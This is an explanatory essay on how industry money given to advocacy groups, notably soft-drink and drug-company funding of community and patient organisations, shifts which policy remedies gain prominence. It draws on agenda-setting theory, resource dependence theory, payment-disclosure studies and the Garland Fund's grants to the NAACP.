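# Industry funding of advocacy and its effect on which policy remedies gain prominence

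## How a policy remedy becomes prominent, and where industry money enters

Industry funding of advocacy is money that companies give to organisations that campaign on public problems, including problems that the companies' own products cause or could solve. For example, drug manufacturers give to patient groups, and soft-drink makers give to community groups. The term covers money from a company, its foundation or its trade association. It excludes personal gifts from executives and employees because the company does not decide where they go, although the givers' interests may be much the same as the company's.

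Industry funding of advocacy groups could affect which remedies those groups promote, though much of the debate is about whether the money wins companies allies. A remedy is a specific policy proposed for a problem, such as a tax, a ban, a warning label or an audit requirement. Most problems have several possible remedies, and advocates have limited time and staff, so working on one remedy leaves less time for the others. Company money could shift that work toward some remedies without anyone lying or breaking the law. The same question arises for AI safety, because the companies that train the most capable AI systems (AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) would have to obey many of the rules that safety groups propose and are also possible donors to those groups.

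### One problem, several remedies

Sugary drinks contribute to obesity. To reduce the harm, a government could run a campaign for more exercise, require a warning label on the bottle, tax the drink, or limit the size of the cup that a restaurant may sell. These remedies place the burden on different groups. An exercise campaign requires time and effort from the people who drink the product, while the maker can go on selling as much as before. A label is cheap to print, but it may reduce the maker's sales if buyers heed it. A tax raises the price, cuts into the maker's margin, or both, depending on how much of it sellers pass on. A size limit restricts what the maker and the restaurant may sell, and a customer who wants more has to buy a second cup.

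An exercise campaign is a consumer-side remedy, one that works only if consumers behave differently. Taxes and size limits are producer-side remedies, which bind producers. A compulsory warning label falls in between, because the law binds producers but the label's effect depends on consumers.

Producer-side remedies can still cost consumers money. Companies that fought a drinks tax in Latin America argued that it would fall hardest on the poorest households, according to *The political economy of sugar-sweetened beverage taxation in Latin America*. The argument suited the companies, but a charity for low-income families could hold the same view for its own reasons, which complicates nearly all the evidence on industry funding.

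The companies themselves have favoured some remedies over others. *The political economy of sugar-sweetened beverage taxation* describes how the industry in South Africa lobbied against a proposed tax, presented physical inactivity as the main cause of diet-related disease and paid for exercise programmes. *Sugary drinks taxation* (Mariath and Martins, 2022) examines what two Brazilian trade associations told legislators at public hearings in 2017 and 2018. One strategy in the analysis is "policy substitution", which means offering another measure in place of the one under discussion.

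### From proposal to adoption

A remedy becomes law in four stages. Someone proposes it, someone pays for people to work on it, officials hear about it, and a legislature or agency adopts it. Many remedies stop partway. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, Signé (2026) asks two separate questions about the later stages. The first is why only some ideas reach a government's agenda when attention and resources are scarce, and the second is why governments never adopt some that do. The order of the stages can also vary. For example, a company may pay a research group before the group proposes a remedy.

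The proposal stage is the easiest to observe because position papers and press coverage show which remedies are under discussion and who supports them. Press counts are crude, however, because an article that ridicules a soda tax counts as much as one that endorses it.

Advocacy budgets are the natural measure for the funding stage. If every group working on a problem divided its spending by remedy, the totals would show the fraction of all advocacy effort that each remedy receives (its remedy share). Groups seldom publish anything so detailed, and many do not even name their donors. *Health Advocacy Organizations* (2013), by Public Citizen, a US campaign group that often opposes drug companies, describes how Sheila Rothman and colleagues checked the websites of health groups that had received grants from the drug company Eli Lilly in the first half of 2007. Of the 161 groups whose websites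 they found, 25 percent disclosed the grant there, and none gave the exact amount.

It is easier to establish whether officials hear a remedy, at least in the United States, where federal agencies ask for public comments on draft rules before making them final. Marianne Bertrand and four other economists used comments from 2003 to 2016 to study links between companies and the non-profits they fund. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary, a non-profit was 3 to 5.5 times as likely to comment on a rule when one of its donors had commented first. The economists also examined how closely the text of an agency's discussion of its final rule resembled a company's own comments. Comments can therefore show who addressed the regulator and, more tentatively, whose arguments it took up. Witness lists for legislative hearings serve a similar purpose.

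One can measure adoption by counting bills introduced and passed, but these counts omit the terms of a law, which matter as much as its existence. In one of the Latin American tax fights, civil society groups recommended a 20 percent soda tax. Legislators and their industry allies cut the rate to 5 percent and exempted some drinks with less sugar before the tax was adopted.

### How remedies disappear and how they last

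Counts of comments, bills and votes miss any remedy that dropped out before anyone filed a comment or drafted a bill. The best-known account of this problem is *Decisions and Nondecisions*, by the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963). They complained that researchers looked for power only in open decisions, where one side wins and another loses. They argued that power also operates through "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by influencing a community's values, institutions and procedures. Someone who can do this can keep a threatening proposal from ever reaching a vote.

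Attempts of this kind are occasionally documented. *Generating Political Commitment for Regulatory Interventions Targeting Dietary Harms and Poor Nutrition* quotes an annual report in which the Australian Beverages Council, a trade association, said it had devoted significant resources to "keeping a tax off the policy table" of both government and opposition. Such candour is unusual, and without it the idea is hard to test. Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that Bachrach and Baratz had confused covert control by particular people with the general bias of a political system, and that their approach gave little help to empirical research. The objection is a strong one here. If no health charity campaigns for limits on cup sizes, a donor may have discouraged the idea or the charities may never have liked it, and the lack of a campaign does not show which.

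John Kingdon asked how a proposal becomes available in the first place. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984; relevant passages reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*), he argued that solutions often come before problems. People develop and promote a solution for their own reasons, such as keeping a job or expanding a department, and then look for a problem it might fit. Meanwhile, a community of researchers, legislative staff and interest-group analysts passes ideas around over lunches, in papers and in testimony, often for years. Kingdon compared this process to the primeval soup from which life arose. Ideas collide and combine, most fade, and the few that last meet certain criteria.

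DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe the framework that grew out of this work. In this framework, problems, policies and politics run as separate streams. When the streams briefly come together, which its scholars call a policy window, an advocate with a proposal ready has a chance to get it adopted.

Kingdon's account suggests that money can affect which remedies gain prominence without putting pressure on anyone, by paying people to keep a proposal ready until a policy window opens. A grant that employs three analysts for a decade makes it more likely that their proposal will be drafted, costed and familiar to officials when a scandal or an election creates an opening. An equally good remedy without a funder may have no one to present it at that moment. Depending on what it pays for, company money may also widen the debate by sustaining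 a proposal that would otherwise have been dropped for lack of staff.

Neither account explains why a group would alter its own position. For that the usual starting point is Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, the founding text of resource dependence theory. Organisations need money, supplies and support from outside in order to survive, and whoever controls those resources gains some control over the organisation. Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, sets out the conditions that make one organisation dependent on another in this theory:

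- The resource is important, either because it makes up a large part of the organisation's total or because the organisation could not function without it.
- The provider has discretion over who gets the resource and how they use it. Every organisation needs electricity, but a power company cannot simply refuse to supply one it dislikes.
- The organisation has few other places to get it.

These conditions apply readily to advocacy. A charity has little to fear from losing a company that provides 2 percent of its income if it has many other donors, but much more to fear if the company provides 60 percent. The terms of the gift matter too. A restricted grant, which the recipient may spend only on purposes the donor names, gives the donor more discretion than a general gift of the same size, and a grant that must be renewed each year gives the donor a regular chance to use that discretion.

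Dependence can also be mutual. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, stress that each party may hold power over the other. A company that wants the good name of a trusted patient group needs something from that group. Dependent organisations also do not always comply. A companion lecture, *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing*, mentions tactics such as withholding information from a provider or citing one provider's demands as a reason to refuse another's.

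The evidence behind the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Pfeffer and Salancik found that Israeli managers whose firms sold more to the government would accept a lower return to invest in an area the government wanted to develop. They also found that American defence contractors that depended more on government work gave more positive replies to women seeking jobs, at a time when the law required affirmative action. Both results are correlations, and managers who already shared the government's aims might have sought out government business. Davis and Cobb add that the book's analyses of mergers and shared directors used data on whole industries, which may reveal little about individual firms. Researchers can therefore use the theory to decide where to look for donors' control over advocacy groups, but not to predict how much control they will find.

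### The forms the money takes

Company money reaches advocates by several routes. *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* documents a few of them in the soda industry. PepsiCo's Refresh Project put $20 million into donations to community groups. PepsiCo and Coca-Cola also belonged to the American Beverage Association, a trade association that lobbied against drinks taxes. Both companies and the association were members of Americans Against Food Taxes, which ran a $10 million television campaign and, despite its name, was made up mostly of food and drink companies. The routes differ in who controls the money and how much an outsider can learn about it. The main ones in the United States are as follows.

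| Form | Who controls the money | What an outsider can usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Company grant | The company's managers | Whatever the company or the recipient chooses to publish |
| Corporate foundation | The foundation's board, often close to the company | Individual grants, from the foundation's tax return |
| Trade association | The association, on behalf of its member companies | The association's own grants, but rarely which member paid for them |
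| Executive's or employee's gift | The individual | Often little, unless the gift goes to a political committee |
| 501(c)(4), a non-profit that may lobby without limit | The organisation's leaders | Its activities, but it need not publicly name its donors |
| Super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates | The committee's organisers | Its donors, although a donor may itself be a 501(c)(4) |

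The last two rows are channels rather than original sources of money, and a company, a trade association or a wealthy executive can give to either. A research grant mostly helps a remedy get through the proposal and funding stages, whereas a 501(c)(4) can lobby legislators for it directly and a super PAC tries to influence who gets elected.

### Selection and steering

A funded group that wants the same thing as its donor may have wanted it before receiving any money, so their agreement alone doesn't show that the donor bought the group's support.

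In a small 2011 survey, Health Action International-Europe, a non-profit that takes no corporate money, asked European patient groups about a proposed EU law that would let drug companies give the public more information about their medicines. Public Citizen reports that all six responding groups with drug-industry money supported the change, and that none of the five without it did. The pattern is striking, even with eleven groups, but it doesn't show whether the money changed the groups' positions or companies gave only to groups that already liked the idea.

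Selection occurs when a donor funds groups that already favour remedies it can accept, and no group changes its position. Steering occurs when a funded group changes what it asks for, or stops asking for something, because of the money. The two can occur together. The French drug bulletin *Prescrire* argued in a dispute with a diabetes association (also recounted by Public Citizen) that companies give only to groups they see as favourable, and that the groups may then adapt slowly, out of gratitude more than corruption.

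An example from Bachrach and Baratz helps distinguish selection from steering. A sentry levels a gun at an approaching man in uniform and orders him to halt. The man halts, but he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped without the gun. The sentry therefore exercised no power over him, they argue. Similarly, a group that would have opposed a soda tax even without its grant is a case of selection. Power in their sense requires a conflict of aims in which one side gives way for fear of losing something it values more. A group that drops its support for the tax to keep its grant meets that description. A group that drifts toward its donor's position out of gratitude does not, because nobody has threatened it, and Bachrach and Baratz would call this influence instead. Both of these count as steering, because the money changed what the group asked for.

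A donor can steer a group without instructing it. Bachrach and Baratz mention in passing that a person may grudgingly conform to what he thinks another wants, and then find that he misread the other's wishes or that no penalty was coming. A charity could likewise abandon a demand to please a company that would not have minded it. A donor may also request only what it expects a group to accept, so a long record of agreement between the two could reflect the donor's caution rather than its influence over the group.

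Timing can help distinguish selection from steering. If a group supported a tax for years, received a grant and then fell silent, selection alone cannot explain the change, though a new director or new evidence might. Bertrand and colleagues' finding that non-profits tend to comment after their donors do also suggests steering, but a company that expects a rule could also give to its natural allies shortly beforehand. Internal documents and the experience of groups that lose a grant can narrow the possibilities further.

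Selection and steering harm the remedies a donor dislikes in different ways. Under selection, a group that wants a size limit on soft drinks still calls for one, but with less money than its rivals. A new donor could restore the balance fairly quickly. Under steering, the group has stopped asking for the limit, and officials may wrongly assume that it weighed the remedy and decided it was not worth having.

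## How donors choose groups, and how that choice alone shifts the remedies

A company can make its preferred remedies more prominent without changing anyone's mind, by funding more advocacy for them. The size of the effect depends on how much the company gives compared with what everyone else spends, and on how other donors respond.

### A worked example of remedy share

If budgets stand in for effort, the remedy share of a remedy r is

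S_r = Σ_g (b_g × f_gr) ÷ Σ_g b_g

where b_g is the yearly budget of group g, f_gr is the fraction of its effort that the group spends on r, and both sums run over all the groups that work on the problem. A group with $2m that spends a quarter of its effort on a tax adds $500,000 to the top of the fraction for the tax and $2m to the bottom.

Suppose ten groups work on a problem and each has $1m. Five spend everything on remedy A, which a company can tolerate, and five spend everything on remedy B, which the company would like to avoid. B gets 50 percent of the spending. The company then gives $10m to the A groups. They now have $15m while the B groups still have $5m, so B's share falls to 25 percent. No group has changed its position, so the shift comes entirely from selection, meaning the company's choice of which groups to fund.

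The company could get the same share by steering. If it gives $1m each to two of the B groups and both switch entirely to A, the three remaining B groups have $3m of the $12m total, which is again 25 percent. This costs the company $2m instead of $10m, and it cuts spending on B from $5m to $3m.

Selection and steering leave B's advocates with the same share of the money but differ in what those advocates can still do. After selection, they can employ the same lawyers and publish the same reports as before, though they are now outspent three to one. Being outspent hurts them a great deal if access is limited. For example, if a legislative committee will hear only four witnesses, A's advocates are likely to fill more of the places. It hurts them less if success depends mainly on having a drafted bill and a few people who can explain it, because $5m still buys as much of that as before. After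 steering, B's advocates have less money as well as a smaller share, so they are worse off in both situations.

Selection also becomes expensive quickly. The company would have to give the A groups $40m to cut B's share to 10 percent, and no gift to them could cut it to zero while the B groups kept their own money. Steering all five B groups at the same hypothetical price of $1m each would cut it to zero for $5m. But some groups would refuse any sum, and a company can't easily tell in advance which ones would switch. With selection, it can read groups' position papers and fund one that already agrees.

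These figures assume that other donors do nothing. The table relaxes that assumption.

| Situation | Spending on A | Spending on B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company gift | $5m | $5m | 50% |
| Company gives $10m to the A groups | $15m | $5m | 25% |
| Same gift, and the A groups' earlier donors stop giving | $10m | $5m | 33% |
| Same gift, and those donors move their $5m to the B groups | $10m | $10m | 50% |
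| Same gift, and the B groups' donors withdraw half their money | $15m | $2.5m | 14% |
| Company gives $1m each to two B groups, which switch to A | $9m | $3m | 25% |
| Same switch, and the two groups' earlier donors stop giving | $7m | $3m | 30% |
| Same switch, and those donors move their $2m to the other B groups | $7m | $5m | 42% |

In the fourth row, the company's money has doubled spending on B, the remedy the company dislikes. That could happen if the A groups' earlier donors knew about the company's gift, also cared about B, and decided that A no longer needed them. The fifth row shows the opposite danger, that donors stop funding B because they expect it to lose.

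A new donor who wanted to restore B to 50 percent would need $10m after the selection and only $6m after the steering. The $6m figure is a little misleading because the two groups that switched took members, expertise and reputations that money alone may not replace. If the company instead withdraws its funding, the A groups in the selection case go back to $1m each and B returns to 50 percent. After steering, the two groups might return to B, or they might stay with A and leave B at 30 percent.

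The formula wrongly treats every dollar as equally persuasive. The fifteenth million spent on A probably changes fewer minds than the first. The formula is also hard to apply, because groups seldom publish how they divide their effort, and most evidence on donors' choices shows only which groups a company pays.

### Where drug companies' money goes

Some of the best records come from drug companies, because industry codes in Europe require them to disclose their payments to patient organisations. In *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK*, Gentilini and Parvanova (2023) compiled the payments companies disclosed for 2020 on their own websites or in an industry database. They found 1,422 payments, worth £22.6 million, from 74 companies to 341 organisations.

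They then checked whether each payer had a commercial interest in the recipient's disease. They classified diseases with a standard international system that groups specific conditions under broader ones, and searched annual reports, company websites and a register of clinical trials for drugs the payer sold or was developing. If a company had a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, they counted a payment to Myeloma UK as a definite match and a payment to Blood Cancer UK, which covers a wider class of diseases, as a probable one. One researcher coded all the payments, and the other recoded a random 30 percent without seeing the first codes.

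Definite matches made up 48 percent of payments and probable matches another 37 percent. Together they accounted for 90 percent of the money, and for 97 percent of the money given to disease-specific organisations. Most of the unmatched payments went to organisations such as hospices and carers' charities, which don't focus on a single disease.

The 90 percent figure would be more informative with a benchmark, because a large company with drugs for dozens of diseases would match many patient groups even if it chose them at random. The "probable" category is also generous. The data cover only one year, the first of the pandemic, and omit companies outside the industry code, such as Vertex, which has a strong position in cystic fibrosis.

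A Swedish study comes closer to supplying the benchmark. *Five years of pharmaceutical industry funding of patient organisations in Sweden* (Mulinari, Vilhelmsson and colleagues, 2020) used 1,337 payment reports for 2014 to 2018 from the Swedish drug industry's central database, in which 46 companies declared about €6.4 million for 77 organisations. The researchers paired each of the ten largest donors with each of the ten best-funded diseases. For each of the 100 pairs, they recorded whether the company sold a drug for the disease and whether it funded a patient organisation for that disease.

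Companies sold a drug for the disease in 59 of the company-disease pairs and gave money in 49 of those, or 83 percent. In the other 41 pairs they gave money only once, when AbbVie funded haemophilia patients. That exception also has a commercial explanation, since AbbVie sells hepatitis C drugs and contaminated blood had infected hundreds of Swedish haemophiliacs with hepatitis C in the 1980s. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two sets of pairs. The test covers only the biggest donors and the best-funded diseases, so it provides little evidence about smaller companies or diseases that donors mostly ignored.

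Mulinari and colleagues ran a second test across the whole range of diseases. They sorted the 139 new drugs that members of the Swedish trade association had launched during the period into 16 broad areas of medicine, then compared the number of drugs in each area with the payments it received. The rank correlation was 0.85 for the number of payments and 0.78 for their value, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Cancer had 46 new drugs and received 37.5 percent of the money. Mental and behavioural disorders had three new drugs and received 0.7 percent, and organisations concerned with depression received nothing. Diseases of the heart and circulation received 4.6 percent, although ischaemic heart disease was Sweden's leading cause of death and disability.

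Both studies classify organisations by disease, so they offer little evidence about which remedy a diabetes group favours for diabetes. They are more relevant to how a health service should divide its budget, where each disease's claim is in effect a rival remedy. Company money makes the claims of patients who could buy a new drug more prominent. About 61 percent of the Swedish money paid for communication, advocacy and similar public work, and 11 percent paid for activities at an annual week of political meetings that ministers, officials and journalists attend. As many as twelve companies jointly funded a single activity there, for example to draw attention to unequal access to cancer drugs before the 2018 election. With that support, a cancer group could make its cause more prominent relative to depression without changing its views.

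Mulinari and colleagues similarly argue that commercially motivated money creates inequalities between patient organisations even where donor and recipient want the same thing. They also say they cannot tell what effect the money had on any organisation, and that some of the pattern may come from groups that refuse company money. A mental health charity that turns down every offer looks the same in the database as one that never gets an offer.

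Payment records also don't rule out that donors steer the groups that accept their money. In the UK data, the largest single payment made up 67.5 percent of an organisation's industry money on average, and many organisations had only one company donor. Gentilini and Parvanova note that earlier research found industry money to be a low share of patient organisations' total income, so this concentration may not mean that the organisations depend on their donors.

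### Donors and the civil rights movement

Payment databases are recent, and few connect a gift to what the recipient did next. To trace that link, researchers have used the archives of social movements, especially the American civil rights movement. The donors in this research were foundations and individuals rather than companies with a product to protect.

The sociologist Herbert Haines studied the funding of civil rights organisations in a 1984 article. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university teaching slides, charts the funding of seven such organisations over the 1950s and 1960s and summarises the interpretation that militancy by radicals increased the money moderates received. In the worked example, suppose the B groups' protests alarm a donor into giving $10m to the A groups. B's share falls to 25 percent because the B groups succeeded in getting attention. Whether the B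 groups have lost anything depends on whether A is a step toward B or a substitute for it.

In 1986, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert combined newspaper data on protests with funding data to ask whether outside money had started the movement they studied, and whether it had co-opted or "channelled" that movement. According to *Organizational Issues*, mobilisation came before the outside funding. Donors therefore did not create the movement, but they could still influence which parts of it grew. Such channelling is selection across a whole movement, since moderate organisations can expand while militant ones stay the same size. The timing also makes the effect of money hard to isolate. If a moderate remedy becomes prominent after donors fund it, the protests that prompted the gifts may also have made it prominent.

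The political scientist Megan Ming Francis goes further in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), arguing that private funders use their money to influence the decisions of civil rights organisations, which she calls "movement capture". Her case is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and its largest early donor, the American Fund for Public Service, usually known as the Garland Fund. The fund received Charles Garland's $1m inheritance in 1922 and was run by a board of left-wing activists and writers. Francis argues that it redirected the NAACP from fighting lynching and mob violence to the campaign against segregated schools that led to the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

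Her evidence comes from the archives of both organisations. She coded the minutes of the NAACP's monthly board meetings from 1911 to 1940 by subject. Racial violence received the most attention every year until 1931, after which education rose sharply. The fund had changed its policy shortly before. Garland had told its directors not to control the policies of the groups they funded, and at first they responded only to applications. In May 1929 they decided to accept only projects that board members or their committees sponsored.

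The correspondence shows how the new policy worked in practice. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black member of the fund's original board, had advised the fund to put anti-lynching work first and listed school funding last of five recommendations. In 1929 a committee that included Johnson proposed a grant of about $300,000, with $10,000 for anti-lynching work, the smallest item in the budget. By 1930 the proposal had shrunk to $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing, with nothing for anti-lynching work. When Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, pressed the NAACP's Walter White for a revised plan, White asked him to be specific and promised, "I will give you what you want." The board approved the grant by six votes to five.

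Francis expects funders to have the most influence when an organisation is young, has few other donors available or has unstable finances. The NAACP met at least the last two conditions. No foundation or individual had given it $1,000 or more before the Garland Fund did, and wealthy donors thought it too radical.

The legal historian John Fabian Witt disagrees with much of this. In *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (2022), he argues that the NAACP's leaders had their own reasons for turning to schools. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited its magazine, had applied for money to study school inequality in the South. Johnson thought better schools would help Black workers enter industry on stronger terms, and White described the 1930 grant as a way to put Black and white labour on an equal footing. By then the fund had spent years on strikes and union organising with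 little success, so its directors had practical reasons to try something else. Most of them had also been sceptical of courts, which makes it harder to see the lawsuits as a plan they had always wanted to impose.

After the stock market crash, the fund paid barely $30,000 of the $100,000 it had promised, yet NAACP lawyers carried on the schools campaign for a quarter of a century. A group that had adopted the issue only for the grant would have had good reason to drop it when most of the money didn't arrive. But by then the NAACP had hired lawyers and drawn up a strategy, which can keep a campaign going whatever its origin. The small payment is therefore good evidence that the fund did not control the campaign in the long run, but much weaker evidence about who chose the issue in 1930.

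Francis anticipates the reply that the NAACP was acting strategically to survive. She accepts that this explains part of the change, but argues that it hides the objections of Black leaders who had to bargain with white donors from a weak position. Du Bois's record doesn't clearly support either side. His study of schools came before the large grant, but the Garland Fund had paid for it, and in 1918 he had criticised white philanthropists for preferring to work for Black people rather than with them.

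The letters are the strongest part of her case, since they show White redrafting a proposal to suit a donor while telling Johnson that the fund already knew what the NAACP wanted. But they do not establish that the NAACP would otherwise have kept lynching as its main issue. Its leaders believed that their 1922 newspaper campaign, which the fund had helped pay for, had sharply reduced lynchings, and such success could itself lead an organisation to take up another cause. The board minutes are also ambiguous, because a large grant for school lawsuits would have made the board spend more of its meetings on them even if its members still cared most about violence.

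Witt once proposed that the NAACP co-opted the fund, but in *Ten Arguments in Radical Fund Part 2* (2025) he finds the question of who co-opted whom less interesting than the changes among the people and groups around the fund. In a companion piece, *Ten Arguments in Radical Fund Part I* (2025), he presents the lawsuits as a central strategy of the wider movement for Black workers and civil rights, and rejects the idea that they competed with it. If he is right, one remedy's share can fall without harming the cause, because the remedies may support each other.

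The case also shows a possibility between the two routes in the worked example. A group usually wants several things, and a donor can fund the one that the group ranks last. Suppose a group with $1m spends $600,000 on campaigning against violence and $100,000 on schools, then receives a $1m grant restricted to schools. It still spends $600,000 on violence, but that is now 30 percent of its spending instead of 60. This is selection among the group's projects, because the group has not given up any demand. It becomes steering if the new work draws staff away from the old until the group stops pressing for something it used to want. Francis describes a partial shift of this kind at the NAACP, which kept asking Congress for an anti-lynching law after 1930 while the schools campaign took up most of its resources.

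### From foundations to companies

Several of these mechanisms do not depend on who the donor is. A company can restrict how a grant is used as easily as a foundation can. Francis borrowed the idea of capture from economic theories about how private firms influence regulators and states, and says her framework could apply to other cases. The order of events in the civil rights research also suggests that studies of companies should allow for the possibility that a company gives because a campaign is already gaining strength.

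The Garland Fund is a weaker guide to the motives of corporate donors. Its directors wanted radical change but disagreed about how to get it, and their income did not depend on whether the NAACP fought lynching or segregated schools. A drug company can often estimate how a policy would affect its sales, which gives it a more definite reason to favour some remedies, and the Swedish payments match companies' product lines closely enough to suggest that they act on it. A company can also renew its gifts every year for as long as it sells the product, while the Garland Fund was spending down its capital to nothing and had little left to withhold.

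A company's self-interest may also make it less effective as a donor. Groups that would take money from sympathetic radicals may refuse it from a manufacturer, or accept it only for work where the manufacturer has no stake. The NAACP's leaders had reason to see the Garland Fund as an ally, which may have made the fund's suggestions harder to resist than a company's.

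## What patient groups funded by drug companies ask for

Drug companies mostly fund groups whose members might take their products, but payment records show little about what those groups then ask governments to do. A patient group worried about an expensive drug could ask the government to pay for it, limit what patients pay at the pharmacy, or make the manufacturer charge less. The manufacturer may gain from the first two and would usually fight the third. Researchers have often counted payments to patient groups but have seldom checked whether groups with company money take different positions from groups without it.

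### How many groups take company money

Public Citizen found that the US drug industry's main lobbying group and 31 of its member companies gave at least $6 billion in grants to more than 20,000 organisations between 2010 and 2022, according to KFF Health News' *Millions of Dollars Flow From Pharma to Patient Advocacy Groups*. This was far more than the industry spent on federal lobbying and campaign contributions, though patient groups received only part of it.

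*Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 26 studies, mostly from rich countries. Fifteen of them estimated the share of patient groups that take money from drug or device companies, and the estimates ranged from 20 to 83 percent. They may vary partly because some researchers looked only at groups' websites while others also used tax records and surveys.

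In a 2017 study, Matthew McCoy and colleagues examined 104 US patient groups with annual revenue above $7.5 million. They found that 86 of them (83 percent) took industry money and 37 had at least one drug, device or biotechnology executive on the board. Rose and colleagues surveyed the leaders of a national sample of US groups in 2013 and 2014, and published the results in 2017. According to *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* (Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues, 2019), 67 percent of these groups took industry money, but only about 12 percent got more than half their funding from it.

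Most of McCoy's large groups also took company money without relying on it heavily. Of the 59 groups for which Fabbri and colleagues give figures, 23 received at least $1 million from industry, but only 11 got a tenth or more of their funding from it. A typical large US group could probably survive without company money, though it might have to close a programme or lay off staff. Some umbrella organisations rely on it far more. Hennessy, Fahey and Larkin (2024) report in *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* that in 2022 industry supplied 98 percent of the International Alliance of Patients' Organizations' funding and two-thirds of the European Patients Forum's.

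Some of the people who run these groups also have ties to industry. BioSpace's *Industry Ties to Patient Advocacy Board Members, Execs Raise Concerns* describes a later Yale study of the 50 US patient groups with the highest revenue. At 74 percent of them, at least one board member had past or present ties to a drug or device company. Half employed people with such ties, and at 22 percent the chief executive or executive director had them.

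The Yale researchers included former ties and looked at a smaller set of richer groups, so their figure does not show that board ties doubled after McCoy's study, which found executives on 36 percent of boards. A director who still works at a drug company has a salary at stake whenever the board discusses drug prices, but one who left ten years ago may have nothing left to gain from the company and may bring useful knowledge of clinical trials.

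### What companies and groups give each other

For *Asset exchange* (2019), Parker, Fabbri and colleagues interviewed 27 people from 23 Australian patient groups and found that the groups and drug companies exchange assets. Companies give money, often badly needed, for events, research, training, information leaflets and disease awareness campaigns. In return, according to Hennessy and colleagues' summary of the research, groups can help companies with advocacy, introduce them to influential doctors, recruit patients for trials and lend them credibility.

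Credibility may be the hardest of these for a company to get elsewhere. A manufacturer that asks a government to buy its drug has an obvious interest in the sale, whereas a patient who needs the drug attracts sympathy. The patient group also has a reason to protect its reputation, because it has little credibility to offer if everyone regards it as a company mouthpiece.

Most of the Australian interviewees described a successful business partnership with drug companies. They knew that the companies might influence them but were confident they could prevent this. Others took the money with misgivings, had no industry funding but were open to it, or thought that their group's mission was incompatible with the industry's. It is hard to assess whether the majority's confidence was justified. People who run a group know more about its decisions than outsiders do, but they may not notice a gradual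 change in what they consider worth asking for, and they have reason to defend an arrangement that pays their staff.

Some patient groups set rules for dealing with company funders. In *Lines in the sand*, another Australian interview study, people from patient groups described pressure from company funders to put company interests first. The study also lists subjects the groups' rules covered, including exclusive sponsorship, brand marketing and who sets the group's agenda. The rules came largely from experience and varied from group to group. A group with a firm rule against marketing a sponsor's brand might still have no rule about which policies it campaigns for.

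*Risky business*, an Australian article on sponsorship, reports that most industry money goes to communication, campaigning, disease awareness and policy work, and that much less goes to patient support or running costs. A group that depends on such grants can more easily hire a campaigner than someone to answer its helpline, even if its members would prefer the helpline.

The clearest accounts of pressure concern groups that relied heavily on company money. Khabsa and colleagues describe the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a large US group that got about three-quarters of its donations, or $23 million, from industry between 2006 and 2008. Companies advised it directly on how to campaign and urged it to lobby against state limits on access to mental health drugs. Its director later admitted that the industry's share had been higher than the group wanted. The companies tried to steer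 the group, but their advice doesn't prove that they succeeded, because people with mental illness had their own reasons to oppose limits on their medicines.

### What researchers know about positions

Only four of the 26 studies in Fabbri and colleagues' review examined whether industry funding was associated with particular positions or information, and only two, covering 37 groups in total, compared the policy positions of groups with and without it. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, the lowest grade on a standard four-level scale. They define that grade to mean that the true effect is likely to differ substantially from the estimate.

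In HAI-Europe's 2011 survey, all six groups funded by drug companies backed the proposed EU law on information about medicines, and none of the five other groups did. If funding were unrelated to the answers, the probability that the six supporters would be exactly the six funded groups would be 1 in 462, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, only 12 of the 22 groups in the sample returned the questionnaire.

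The results were much less striking for two other proposals in the survey. One of the six funded groups supported broadcast advertising, as did one of the five others. Two of the six would allow disease-awareness advertisements to mention brands, compared with one of the five others. Drug companies could expect to gain from both proposals, so the funded groups were not simply endorsing whatever would help their donors.

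The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposed guidelines to reduce harm from opioid painkillers. Fifteen of 17 patient groups without industry money supported the recommendations, compared with four of nine groups with money from opioid makers. Funding may not explain all of this gap, because groups for people in chronic pain have their own reason to worry about limits on painkillers and are also the groups that opioid makers would be most likely to fund.

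A third study in the review looked at what 16 groups' websites told women about the harms of breast cancer screening. Groups with industry money mentioned an average of 3.7 items on a list of 17, while those without it mentioned 10. Fabbri and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). Khabsa and colleagues described the same study more starkly, reporting that every funded group gave biased information and that the unfunded groups questioned the value of screening. They still concluded that the effect of funding on groups' views "remains unclear", because the only other study they found on the question showed no association.

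*Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views* (Lexchin, 2019) examined patient groups' submissions to two bodies that advise Canada's public drug plans on which medicines to cover. Two readers, who did not know which groups had declared ties to companies, classed each group's view of the drug as positive, neutral or negative. Groups with ties to the drug's maker were positive in 191 of 216 submissions (88 percent). Groups with ties only to other companies were positive in all 29 of their submissions, and groups with no ties in 22 of 23.

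The result is good evidence against the idea that groups support coverage of a new drug only because its maker pays them, but it is a weak test of any broader claim. Almost every submission was favourable, so funding could not have raised support much further, and groups that saw no need for a drug may not have written at all. The readers also looked for words such as "effective" and "improvement", which a group could use to describe a drug even if it thought the price was outrageous.

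The two reviews differ partly because they covered different kinds of questions. Fabbri and colleagues say that in all four of their studies, the interests of patients or the public conflicted with those of companies. In Lexchin's study, patients who needed a drug and the company that sold it usually wanted the same decision. Funding may matter mainly where interests conflict, but with so few studies, this is only a plausible hypothesis. None of the studies in the Fabbri review followed groups over time either, so the differences they found could arise because companies fund groups that already agree with them or because funding changes what groups ask for.

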